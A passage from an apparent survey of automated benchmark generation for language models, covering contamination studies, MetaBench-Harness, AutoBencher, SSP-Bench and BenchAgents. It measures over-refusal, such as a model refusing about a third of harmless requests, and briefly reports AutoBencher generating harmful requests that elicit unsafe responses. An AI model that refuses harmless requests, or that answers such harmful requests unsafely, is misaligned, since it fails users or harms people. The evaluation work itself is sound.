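*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of edit to the same 279 competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two versions of each problem, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that needs a different method. Both versions have new answers. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. Its score on the simple versions suggests that memorised answers don't explain the drop on the hard ones. Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of a sample of 20 errors to memorisation, but mostly of solution methods that the model applied where they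 no longer worked.

The original problems came from both the training and test portions of the MATH benchmark. With simple edits, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Both sets received the same kind of edits, so familiarity with the training problems is by far the best explanation for the drop.

Some of the score drops reported on new versions of a benchmark may be too small to need explaining. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and replaced their numbers, which made some of the intermediate results larger. The paper described arithmetic difficulty as an unlikely cause of the drops it reported. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the analysis and found no statistically significant effect from the new versions, but it did not include the leading proprietary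 models.

The most direct method is to contaminate a model on purpose. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the original test items and found that its advantage over the untrained version shrank on the rewritten ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, did this on a larger scale, with ten models, five benchmarks and 20 ways of rewriting items. They used two measures:

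- *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite.
- *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

A rewrite can fail on either measure even if the overall score stays the same, because a model may gain some questions and lose others. These are the results for some of the methods on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after heavy contamination:

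| Change to the items | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Reorder the answer options | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Combine six kinds of rewording | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Write a related question that requires analysis | 0.666 | 0.964 |

Sun and colleagues found that none of the 16 methods that preserve meaning gave significantly better resistance than the unchanged items on every benchmark. Four methods that write different questions did better on both benchmarks where they were tried, but their fidelity was low. In one case, a request for the products of a chemical reaction became a comparison of that reaction with others. In another, "in the United States" was added to "At what age can you vote?", which made the stored answer wrong.

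Fidelity can be low even when a rewrite preserves the problem. Reordering the options doesn't change the problem, yet it changed the result on about 19% of the MMLU questions, so some of the models' original answers must have been little better than guesses.

Contamination doesn't always raise scores. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared matched training runs with and without benchmark data and found substantial score differences on some benchmarks and none on others.

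Recent evidence suggests that exposure is common. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' scores on 89 software tasks with their scores on slightly modified versions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The modified tasks may have been harder, which could explain these drops. But the paper also found that base models could be made to reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt, which is much harder to explain without contamination.

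### Letting the generator revise itself

Benchmark Self-Evolving applies the same six operations however the target models perform. Some newer systems use the models' results to decide what to write next. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses where agents get stuck and uses this to generate further tasks. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also revises the generator.

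A harness here is the set of prompts, settings and scripts that turns seed items into a benchmark. In each round, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 proposes variations on the seeds, then writes tasks, each with a grading program. The program must accept a correct answer, reject a wrong one and report an error for malformed output. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, then attempt the tasks. The system favours harnesses whose tasks produce low average scores and a large gap between the two models.

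Between rounds, the agent reads the records and suggests several changes to the harness. It rates them, selects one or occasionally two, and edits the instructions for the next round. Chen and colleagues ran ten rounds on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and five on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The final sets contain 100 and 30 tasks, respectively. The search did not use the last three models in the table, which were scored in their reasoning modes.

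| Model | AIME, original → final | CodeContests, original → final |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.3% → 63.3% | 83.5% → 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 6.7% → 10.0% | 58.6% → 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.0% → 33.3% | 78.8% → 77.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 90.0% → 53.3% | 93.5% → 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% → 16.7% | 79.9% → 58.5% |

Revising the harness seems to matter. With a fixed harness, DeepSeek-V3.1 still scored 81.7% on the evolved AIME problems.

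The results are a less clear measure of mathematical ability. Claude Sonnet 5 was behind the last three models on the original AIME problems but ahead of them on problems it wrote itself, which is consistent with self-bias. The length limit may also have affected the results. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 28,982 tokens (word fragments) per response, close to the limit of 32,000, so it may have reached the limit on some problems.

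In the first round on CodeContests, formatting errors made tasks that were too easy look hard. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 30.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 25.8%, but 121 of their 180 responses had failed because of formatting, such as explanatory text around the answer. After the agent changed the harness to require clear answer markers, the scores rose to 94.8% and 59.1%.

Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge whether each task was a sensible development of its seed, measured the intended skill and had a reliable grader. In the final round, 70% of the tasks in each set passed all three checks, compared with averages of 44% and 49% across all rounds. On a sample of tasks, people agreed with Claude's overall verdict 80% of the time, but agreed with it on whether a task measured the intended skill only 68% of the time.

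### What the new items inherit

A seed dataset saves money and effort. According to Sun and colleagues, the 448 expert questions in GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, cost over $120,000. A seed dataset also supplies a known format and answers that people have already worked out, which a paraphrased question can reuse.

*ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the numbers in a seed problem and supplies the original answer instead. A reversed version of Janet's problem could state that she earns $18 a day and ask how many eggs her ducks lay. The new answer, 16, is in the original text, so no model has to calculate it.

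Mistakes in the seed items can carry over to the new ones too. Wang and colleagues' pre-filter should remove many wrong reference answers, because GPT-4 is unlikely to give the same wrong answers. But it also discards correct items that GPT-4 cannot solve, which would be the most useful ones for testing a stronger model. If the reference answers for the 100 StrategyQA items were all right, the filter discarded 17 such items.

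New items keep the seed's scope only if the changes are modest. By the ninth round, MetaBench-Harness had turned a CodeContests problem that asks for a list of numbers satisfying an equation into a search for a planted flaw in a checking program. In the final AIME set, 70% of the tasks require the response to follow a specified data format, and problems that need a general formula have disappeared. The original answers are of little use for such tasks, and comparisons with scores on the seed benchmark become doubtful.

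Exposure in training data is the hardest problem to remove. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes how its effects can persist after items are reworded. Sun and colleagues found that larger changes reduce the effect, but these changes also require new answers and checks.

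## How can a model search for topics on which other models fail?

MetaBench-Harness favours variations on existing items that lower models' scores and widen the gap between them. *AutoBencher* applies similar criteria to whole topics. The user names a broad subject, such as economics, and the system searches within it for the narrower topic that best meets the criteria. Li and colleagues posted the paper in July 2024 and revised it in February 2025, so its results are now out of date.

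### What makes a topic worth choosing

Each candidate dataset in AutoBencher has a description, which is usually just the name of a topic, such as "Fordism". The system judges it on four properties:

- *Salience*: the topic is important enough to test. For knowledge questions, this means that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. For mathematics, people decide.
- *Difficulty*: 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
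- *Separability*: the mean absolute deviation of the models' accuracies, or how far they lie from their average.
- *Novelty*: 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those that earlier benchmarks would predict. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Salience is a condition that a topic either meets or fails. The other three properties add up to the objective, which the system tries to make as large as possible:

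objective = novelty + 1 × difficulty + 10 × separability

Li and colleagues chose the weights of 1 and 10 to put the three terms on similar scales. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 on a topic. The best model gets 0.60, so the difficulty is 0.40. The models' accuracies differ from their mean of 0.55 by 0.033 on average, which is the separability. After weighting, difficulty adds 0.40 to the objective and separability adds 0.33. Novelty adds nothing if earlier benchmarks predicted the same order, which leaves the total at 0.73, but adds 2 if they predicted the reverse order.

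A topic can be selected even if it isn't hard. With model accuracies of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20, the difficulty is only 0.10, but separability contributes 2.33 to the score.

### The search

In the experiments on knowledge and skills, GPT-4 Turbo proposed the topics and wrote the questions. Each of the eight rounds had five steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics, taking into account the topics and accuracies from earlier rounds.
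2. The system removes any topic that isn't salient.
3. GPT-4 Turbo writes 50 questions and answers on each remaining topic, with the help of an outside source.
4. A single target model, called the candidate, answers the questions without that source.
5. The system records the candidate's accuracy on each topic for use in the next round.

This produces at most 40 topics and 2,000 questions. The system then calculates the full objective for every topic, selects the highest-scoring one and generates a larger dataset of 300 to 500 new questions on it. Novelty and separability require results from many models, so the system uses them only in this final ranking. Until then, the candidate's accuracy is the only feedback.

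The outside source, which the paper calls privileged information, lets GPT-4 Turbo write questions that it could not otherwise answer. Given a Wikipedia article on the Permian extinction, it only has to turn a sentence into a question and copy the answer, whereas the candidate has to answer from memory. For questions in other languages, GPT-4 Turbo writes them in English, where it is more reliable, and then translates them. For mathematics, it writes Python code with each question and uses the code's output as the answer.

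Without the advantage of privileged information, difficulty fell to 0.0, meaning that the best model answered every question correctly. This advantage depends on the target model not having web access, since it could otherwise find the same Wikipedia article.

A run used about 750,000 tokens and cost around $15. Writing the questions took three quarters of the tokens, and proposing topics took less than 6%.

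### Results from 2024 and 2025

Li and colleagues compared the generated datasets with human-made ones, using parts of MMLU for history, economics and science, XOR QA for other languages, and the Mathematics Dataset for mathematics. Each cell in the table below gives the human-made figure followed by the AutoBencher figure. The last column combines the published figures using the weights above.

| Subject | Novelty | Difficulty | Separability | Objective |
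|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.103 → 0.440 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.46 → 1.25 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.056 → 0.321 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.30 → 1.01 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.400 → 0.475 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.82 → 1.18 |
| Other languages | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.606 → 0.113 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 1.28 → 1.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.386 → 0.514 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 2.41 → 2.57 |

Li and colleagues report that AutoBencher reduced the rank correlation by 27%, raised difficulty by 22% and increased the accuracy gaps between models by 1%. They also claim improvements in every subject, but the table contradicts this. The mathematics questions separated the models less well than the human-made ones. The questions in other languages were much easier than the human-made ones, which even did better on AutoBencher's own objective.

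The three percentages closely match the average changes, in percentage points, for history, economics and science alone. Across all five subjects, the correlation falls by 35 points, but difficulty rises by only 6 points and separability drops slightly.

Feedback from earlier rounds made the questions harder. In a version without it, where GPT-4 Turbo was told only to propose important, difficult and varied topics, difficulty fell from 0.440 to 0.257 in history, from 0.321 to 0.206 in economics and from 0.475 to 0.144 in science. Li and colleagues write that this version still beat the human-made datasets on all measures, but its science questions were far easier than MMLU's.

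Some models did surprisingly well or badly on the selected topics. Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6th on the human-made economics tests but came 16th on Fordism, while the small open model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd.

When AutoBencher searched for harmful requests instead, the models gave unsafe responses to 38% of the requests it generated, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two human-made sets. The rate was 45% for an attack that optimises extra text for each HarmBench request.

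### What a score on the worst topic means

When the system selects a dataset because models fail on it, scores on that dataset are a poor measure of the models' average ability. A model that knows most of economics well could still do badly on Fordism, and its Fordism score would greatly understate its knowledge of economics. Li and colleagues accept this and present AutoBencher as a complement to human-made benchmarks.

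Chance makes the problem worse, because an accuracy near 50% measured on 50 questions has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Among 40 topics, the one that looks hardest will often be one where the candidate scored below its true accuracy by chance. The new questions for the final dataset largely correct this because they test the models on the same topic again, but they can't make the topic more typical of its subject.

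Faulty items can also mislead the search. Suppose a model can answer 90% of the questions on a topic, but a fifth of the stored answers are wrong. The grader will mark only about 72% of the model's responses as correct, so the topic will look harder than it is and be more likely to be selected. Writing new questions helps little if GPT-4 Turbo keeps making the same kind of mistake.

The main safeguard is privileged information, which should keep most of the answers correct. Human checks found errors in about 5% of items, too few to explain a difficulty of 0.44. However, a question can be flawed even if its answer is correct. One published question asks what happened to ammonoids (extinct relatives of squid) during the Permian extinction, but the stored answer describes a decline ten million years earlier. Both examples for "Probability of two dependent events" involve independent events.

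Li and colleagues also had people write questions on the selected topics, which helps to separate the difficulty of a topic from the way GPT-4 Turbo asks about it:

| Subject | MMLU | Selected topic, questions by GPT-4 Turbo | Selected topic, questions by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.103 | 0.440 | 0.269 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.321 | 0.130 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.475 | 0.268 |

Roughly 40% to 60% of the difficulty disappeared when people wrote the questions. GPT-4 Turbo may have picked more obscure details from the articles or worded its questions less clearly. The history and economics topics still seem harder than the MMLU subjects, but the science topic seems easier. So the search found real weaknesses in two of the three subjects, though they were smaller than the results on GPT-4 Turbo's questions suggested.

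### Selecting single items instead of topics

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, use a similar search to test safety, security and privacy. They criticise AutoBencher for giving a whole topic a single difficulty score, taking feedback from only one model and using no outside source for its safety prompts. SSP-Bench scores each item separately and covers four kinds of behaviour:

- *Safety*: refusing harmful requests.
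- *Over-refusal*: answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
- *Hallucination*: avoiding false answers to factual questions.
- *Privacy*: withholding personal details contained in a document.

Wikipedia supplies the facts for the hallucination items and the background for the over-refusal items. Many of the safety prompts start from a public database of AI incidents. For privacy, code inserts invented names, addresses and other details into legal and medical documents, so the system has an exact record of what a model should withhold.

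Three separate groups of models take part. During generation, three small open models attempt the new items, and their results guide the next round. The privacy items skip this stage because they come from fixed templates. A second group of open models then attempts the whole pool to provide the scores for selection. The finished test is given to 24 other models, which are kept out of selection so that their own failures can't determine which items they face.

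SSP-Bench's four objectives share some names with AutoBencher's but are defined differently. An item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it. Its separability is p(1 − p), where p is the share that succeed. Diversity measures how much the item's text differs from that of other selected items, and novelty measures how much it differs from that of items in the older benchmark. AutoBencher bases novelty on the ranking of the models, so a reworded old question could count as novel there but not in SSP-Bench.

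Separability has a weight of 5, the highest of the four. If four out of ten models pass an item, its separability is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which adds 1.2 to the objective. If all ten fail, the item has the maximum difficulty of 1 but a separability of 0. The separability term offers some protection against faulty items, because a wrong stored answer tends to make every model fail. It offers less protection against ambiguous items, which may split the models and so look especially useful.

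The weight on separability made little difference. Deniz and colleagues rate a test by combining the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point with how consistent the ranking is when they repeat the generation. On safety, the full objective scored 0.954, difficulty alone 0.947, and random selection from the same pool 0.896. On hallucination, the figures were 0.863, 0.861 and 0.835.

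Most of the quality therefore comes from the pool. SSP-Bench also selects much less strictly than AutoBencher. It keeps 38% of the safety pool and 72% of the over-refusal pool, whereas AutoBencher keeps one topic out of up to 40.

The choice of steering models also made little difference. Replacing the three small models with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced almost the same final ranking on safety (correlation 0.93).

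### What SSP-Bench found in 24 models

Deniz and colleagues compared the new scores with those from aiXamine, an older fixed benchmark. The last column below is the average rank correlation between three independent runs of the generator, converted from the paper's stability score.

| Behaviour | Items | Range of old scores (points) | Range of new scores (points) | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
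| Safety | 1,768 | 14.1 | 47.7 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 1,281 | 50.7 | 46.5 | 0.74 |
| Over-refusal | 684 | 27.4 | 32.2 | 0.85 |
| Privacy | 5,000 | 42.7 | 47.3 | 0.96 |

The range widened greatly only for safety. On hallucination it shrank slightly, and most models did about equally well. The four best models, led by GPT-5 mini, ranked in the same order as on the old benchmark.

The old and new safety rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.016. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to the old score, which averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two that run its output through a filter for harmful language. When the old score includes only the refusal tests, the correlation rises to 0.67.

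Mixing the tests probably distorts the old ranking, but the explanation for the two filters is less convincing. Their correlation with the new ranking is slightly negative, though too weak to distinguish from zero. The Qwen 3.5 models also refused nearly every harmful request, and a refusal should contain nothing harmful, yet they scored only about 42% on one of the filters. That test may score refusals incorrectly.

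These five Qwen models took the bottom five places on the old safety benchmark but places three to six on the new one, with two tied for sixth. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the two benchmarks is about −0.10 across all 24 models. Removing the Qwen models raises it to 0.26.

The safety percentages are unreliable. GPT-4o scores 68.0% in the main results, but an appendix comparing two LLM judges reports 42.0% with the judge used there and 92.6% with the other. For Gemma 3 27B, the three figures are 85.5%, 13.5% and 75.5%. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores because the two judges rank the models similarly. But the 72-point gap between Gemma 3 27B's two scores from the same judge is hard to explain, and it casts doubt on the reported drop in safety within the Gemma 3 family, from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest.

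Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused or safely handled 99.3% of the harmful requests but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues conclude that current training methods can't separate the two behaviours. But in their own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93.2% on safety and answered 96.8% of the harmless requests.

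On privacy, no model scored above 53.9%, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the request. On average, the models revealed the protected details 93.9% of the time when the prompt asked for a paraphrase of the document, but only 14.9% of the time when it was written as a database query. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 93.4% to zero. But people who ask for a paraphrase of a patient record may well expect it to include the patient's name, so some of these "leaks" could be correct responses to an ordinary request.

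## How do LLM agents build a benchmark from a task description?

In AutoBencher, a language model picks the topics, but people decided beforehand that each knowledge item would be a question with one stored answer. BenchAgents leaves more of the design to the model. Butt and colleagues give the system a written description of a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and four LLM agents then decide how the items should vary, how to produce and check them, and how to grade the responses.

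### The four agents

Each agent is GPT-4o with its own set of prompts, which come from the developers or from another agent.

| Agent | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The task description and, optionally, some sample prompts | Plans for generation, verification and evaluation |
| Generation | The task description and the generation plan | Code that draws the settings, then the items themselves |
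| Verification | The verification plan, the generation code and each new item | Checks in the form of code or prompts, then a verdict on the item |
| Evaluation | The evaluation plan, the generation code and each response | Grading code or prompts, then a pass or fail for each condition |

The planning agent first writes the generation plan, which the generation agent turns into code and shares with the other agents. The planning agent waits for this code before planning the checks and grading, so that they can match the items the code produces. Developers can edit the plans and code along the way. Using separate agents also makes it easier to trace a fault to one stage.

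The agents do much of their work before any items are generated, writing the code and prompts that the system then runs once per item. Code can draw the number of participants in a scheduling problem evenly from a chosen range, whereas asking GPT-4o for 2,000 such problems would probably produce many variations on a few familiar set-ups.

Code can check whether ten calendars share a free hour, but it can't easily tell whether a sentence is ambiguous. In the calendar benchmark, code therefore generates the schedules, tests whether a solution exists and grades the responses. GPT-4o writes the prompt, then checks that it is clear, includes every condition and gives the right values. Butt and colleagues also had the evaluation agent produce a model-based grader, but chose the code-based one because it could test every condition.

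### Parameters and constraints

The generation plan contains two kinds of setting. Parameters describe the situation in the prompt, such as the number of participants. Constraints restrict what counts as a correct answer, such as the length of the meeting. A user can fix either kind, so both count as controllable parameters in the wider sense of the BenchAgents table. These are the settings in the calendar plan after the developers had edited it:

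| Setting | Kind | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Parameter | 2 to 10 |
| Days | Parameter | 1 to 7 |
| Free blocks per person per day | Parameter | Minimum and maximum, each from 1 to 5 |
| Length of a free block | Parameter | Minimum of 15 to 60 minutes, maximum of 60 to 240 |
| Hours covered by the schedule | Parameter | From 6:00–9:00 to 17:00–20:00 |
| Meeting length | Constraint | 15 to 120 minutes |
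| Buffer before and after | Constraint | None, or 5 to 30 minutes |
| Excluded times | Constraint | Weekends, early mornings, evenings, 12:00–13:00 or 16:00–17:00 |
| Priority | Constraint | If on, the meeting must take the first available slot |

Every item also has the constraint that all participants must be free.

Only constraints need grading rules. Adding a participant to a scheduling task gives the target model more to read, but a correct slot is still one when everyone is free. If the task requires a buffer, an answer can also fail by leaving out the buffer, so the evaluation agent has to write a test for that.

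The listed values allow 5,760 combinations of constraints, not counting differences between schedules. Some combinations don't fit every set of parameters. For example, a two-hour meeting with half-hour buffers needs three free hours in a row, which no participant has if the longest block is 60 minutes. The function that draws the constraints can avoid such cases because it takes the parameters as input.

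The constraints are similar to those in Natural Plan, the older scheduling benchmark, apart from the buffer, which Natural Plan lacks.

### From the plan to an item

The generation agent writes four functions for the calendar benchmark. For each item, the system runs them in order and then calls GPT-4o:

1. The first function draws the parameters.
2. The second draws the constraints.
3. The third draws a candidate answer that fits the constraints, meaning a day and time for the meeting.
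4. The fourth draws the participants' schedules, using the parameters and the candidate answer.
5. GPT-4o writes the prompt from the schedules and constraints.

Random schedules would often have no solution, so it helps to choose the answer first. If ten people are each free half the time, at random, any given hour would suit all ten about once in a thousand, and a week with 70 possible hours would contain a common one only about 7% of the time. If the code starts with a time and builds everyone's schedule around it, at least one solution should exist. The SynLogic futoshiki generator also started from a solution, but then chose its inequality signs without using that solution.

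One published item has two participants and three days. It asks for a 60-minute meeting with a five-minute buffer on either side, so both people must be free for 70 minutes in a row. These are all the times when both are free for at least an hour:

| Both free | Minutes | Long enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:30–12:30 | 180 | Yes |
| Monday 16:00–17:15 | 75 | Yes |
| Tuesday 07:00–10:15 | 195 | Yes |
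| Tuesday 10:45–11:45 | 60 | No, ten minutes short |
| Tuesday 12:15–16:00 | 225 | Yes |
| Tuesday 17:00–18:00 | 60 | No, ten minutes short |
| Wednesday 07:00–08:00 | 60 | No, ten minutes short |
| Wednesday 09:45–11:45 | 120 | Yes |
| Wednesday 13:30–18:00 | 270 | Yes |

A model that doesn't account for the buffers could easily choose one of the three 60-minute windows by mistake. One of these is on Tuesday morning, from 10:45, when the second person becomes free, to 11:45, when the first has to leave.

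The six longer windows allow many start times. If meetings can start every five minutes, there are 135 correct answers, and a grader that compared responses with the candidate answer would reject 134 of them. The finished item therefore contains the prompt, parameters and constraints but no stored answer, and the grading code tests the response against each constraint.

The response "Tuesday 10:45–11:45" gives the meeting the right length at a time when both people are free, but leaves no room for the buffers. If the grader counts only the three conditions in the prompt, the response scores two thirds, or zero under the stricter measure, which requires all of them.

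The priority rule is harder to grade. Under it, the item above would have only one correct answer, and the candidate might not be it, because the random schedules can leave an earlier slot open. The earliest slot also depends on when meetings may start. It begins at 09:35 on Monday if meetings can start at any five-minute mark, but at 09:45 if they must start on the quarter hour. The task description calls this granularity and explains it, but the published prompt gives no value for it. A model could find the earliest possible start time and still be marked wrong by a grader that uses longer intervals.

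The example also exceeds the plan's four-hour limit on free blocks, since the first person is free for five and a half hours on Wednesday afternoon. The code may join neighbouring blocks, or the item may come from an earlier version of the plan. Either way, a parameter's value doesn't always describe the finished prompt exactly.

### A benchmark for long texts

The second benchmark asks for a long piece of writing that follows a set of rules. The task description names five kinds of writer, each with a type of text: a chef writes a recipe, a teacher a lesson plan, a student an essay, a researcher a scientific article and an engineer a technical report. It also defines six kinds of constraint. The plan gives an example of each for every writer, including these for the engineer:

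| Constraint | What it does | Example for a technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Requires certain content | Include a section on safety |
| Negative | Forbids certain content | Make no speculative statements |
| Positional | Fixes where something goes | Put the executive summary at the beginning |
| Sequencing | Fixes the order of several things | Start with an introduction, then give the methodology, results and conclusions |
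| Conditional | Applies only in certain cases | If there are calculations, show the steps |
| Iterative | Repeats a rule for each thing in a list | End every section with a summary |

Code does less here than in the calendar benchmark. It samples the writer and the number of constraints of each kind. GPT-4o generates the topic and writes the constraints one at a time, given the earlier ones, then turns them into a prompt.

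One resulting item is a prompt to write a scientific article on underfitting, where a machine-learning model is too simple to capture the patterns in its data. The article must explain the problem, discuss at least three remedies and give several examples. It must not mention specific datasets, proprietary software or overfitting, the opposite problem. Some requirements are conditional. For example, if the article mentions neural networks, it must include an example from deep learning. A writer can meet this requirement by not mentioning neural networks, so a conditional constraint may test very little in some responses.

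The item has no positional or sequencing constraints. These two kinds often conflict because both determine where content goes, and a text has only one beginning. Read literally, the engineer's examples require the report to start with both an executive summary and an introduction. Most people would simply put the summary first, but a strict LLM judge could fail either order. The researcher's examples have the same conflict between an abstract and an introduction.

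GPT-4o still generated contradictory constraints when it was shown the earlier ones, and 27% of the generated items failed the feasibility check. BenchAgents discards items that fail any check, which leaves the final benchmark with fewer positional and sequencing constraints than other kinds. This filtering changes what the benchmark measures because it removes many of the items that would have tested these two kinds together.

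Some rules in the plan also seem to conflict with the task description, which forbids constraints that need outside knowledge. For example, the student's essay must include at least three references to academic sources, but the prompt doesn't supply any, so the target model has to remember them or make them up.

### How seven models did in 2024

Each benchmark has 2,000 items. Butt and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral 2407 and the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

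The models met many of the individual constraints but met all of them at once much less often, so most scores fell by nearly half under the stricter measure. Butt and colleagues conclude that models struggle to satisfy several constraints together. However, much of this gap could appear even if combining constraints caused no extra difficulty. A model that meets each of seven constraints 90% of the time, with independent errors, will meet all seven only 48% of the time.

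On the calendar benchmark, o1-preview had the smallest gap between the two measures. It did less well on the long texts, where it also had trouble meeting every constraint. The partial scores for the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because the text benchmark scores constraints by type instead of individually. For example, if an article on underfitting must avoid datasets, proprietary software and overfitting, a single mention of overfitting loses it the credit for all its negative constraints.

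Larger models did better at scheduling. Llama 405B beat Mistral 2407, which beat Llama 70B. At writing long texts, Mistral beat both Llamas and matched GPT-4o. Butt and colleagues attribute this to the writing task being more open-ended, though errors by the LLM judge could also have blurred the differences. Responses were limited to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, which may have cut off some articles before their conclusions.

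In scheduling, models scored lowest on availability, buffers and priority, all of which require tracking several calendars. Scores were consistently low on items with the priority rule, perhaps partly because of the question of granularity. In the text benchmark, models had the most trouble with conditional, iterative and sequencing constraints. No model reached 60% on items that combined positional and sequencing constraints, which Butt and colleagues attribute to ambiguity about how to apply them together. Any contradictory items that the filter missed would also have lowered these scores.

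Most of the models also often failed to recognise problems without a solution. They gave the correct answer, that no slot existed, in less than 40% of such cases, compared with about 70% for o1-preview. The source of these items is unclear, since BenchAgents discards items that fail the feasibility check. Butt and colleagues must have kept some of the rejected items or produced infeasible ones separately.

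The 70% also needs to be read alongside the results on solvable items, because o1-preview, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 2407 were among the models most likely to answer that no slot existed, whether or not this was true. A model that always gave that answer would recognise every infeasible problem but be useless as an assistant.

This habit lowered the three models' scores on easy constraints such as meeting length, because a response that proposes no slot has no length to check. The other models tended to propose a slot that met some of the conditions. On a solvable item, partial credit therefore gives a wrong time a higher score than a wrong claim that no time exists, although both answers fail to solve the task.

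*BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning problems in Bangla, shows how misleading accuracy can be when some problems are infeasible, as 25.6% of its items are. Without step-by-step reasoning, a 27-billion-parameter model declared 46.9% of all items infeasible and answered 30.9% correctly. Judging by its other scores, more than half of those correct answers must have been verdicts of infeasibility. With reasoning, the model answered 80.3% correctly, and the share of solvable problems it wrongly declared infeasible fell from 41.0% to 2.0%. The best reasoning set-up reached 98.7% accuracy.

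Unlike the calendar benchmark, *BANGLAPLAN* scores responses by exact match, with tie-break rules to choose among plans. This simplifies grading, but a model can lose marks for a plan that meets the main constraints if it gets the tie-break wrong. In an audit of wrong plans, a small model mostly violated hard constraints, while more of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors involved tie-breaks.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), by three of the five BenchAgents authors and other colleagues, reused the BenchAgents calendar items. It found that reasoning models improved most on buffers and priority, but priority remained difficult.

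### The 2025 revision

The October 2025 revision by Butt and colleagues adds causal reasoning and images. It keeps the same four stages, and developers still give feedback on the agents' work.

The additions test the method more broadly. Both original benchmarks give the target model a list of conditions to satisfy, which suits a system that writes one grading rule per constraint. A question about what caused an event may have no such list, so the system needs another way to establish the right answer. With images, it must also make sure the question matches the picture. Task Me Anything solved this problem by working from scene graphs and artificial scenes.

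## How precisely can the difficulty of generated items be controlled?

All seven systems in the BenchAgents table have a favourable mark for controllable parameters, so the column doesn't distinguish them. The mark can mean three different things. Users may be able to set the structure of an item, such as the number of people in a scheduling problem. They may be able to set the mix of items in a dataset, such as the share of problems with ten people. Or they may be able to set the items' difficulty for models, for example by asking for a test on which a given model scores 50%.

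| System | What the user can set | What this controls |
|---|---|---|
| DyVal | Depth, width, extra links and irrelevant sentences | Structure |
| Task Me Anything | The contents of a scene and the choice of task plans | Structure and mix |
| BenchAgents | Parameters, constraints and their ranges | Structure and mix |
| Benchmark Self-Evolving | Which of six operations to apply | Mix |
| EvoEval | The kind of rewrite, including one meant to be harder | Mix |
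| "Yuan et al." | Probably the ability that a question tests | Mix |
| AutoBencher | The subject and the weight on difficulty | Difficulty, but only upwards |

None of the seven can aim at a particular level of difficulty. AutoBencher comes closest, but its objective always favours harder topics.

### Why structure is only a proxy

A problem generated from many steps can have a short solution. In an arithmetic task by Dsouza and colleagues, the target model must find a sequence of operations that turns one number into another. Each operation uses the current number for both operands, so subtraction always gives 0. A problem generated from a ten-step sequence that ends in a subtraction looks difficult, but a single subtraction also solves it, because the grader accepts any sequence with the right result.

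Small problems can also be hard. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) searched DyVal's settings for problems that GPT-5.4 nano got wrong unusually often for their size. Of the 100 highest-ranked settings, 89 had a depth of two or three, and the model failed about 91% of the time on the top ten. When the search ignored size, 76 of the top 100 had depths of seven to ten. Depth does affect difficulty, but a user who judged difficulty by depth alone would miss many of the model's failures.

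Asking a language model to write items of a given difficulty is not a reliable alternative. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested whether models could predict how hard people had found questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the questions' difficulty, perhaps because they were easy for it.

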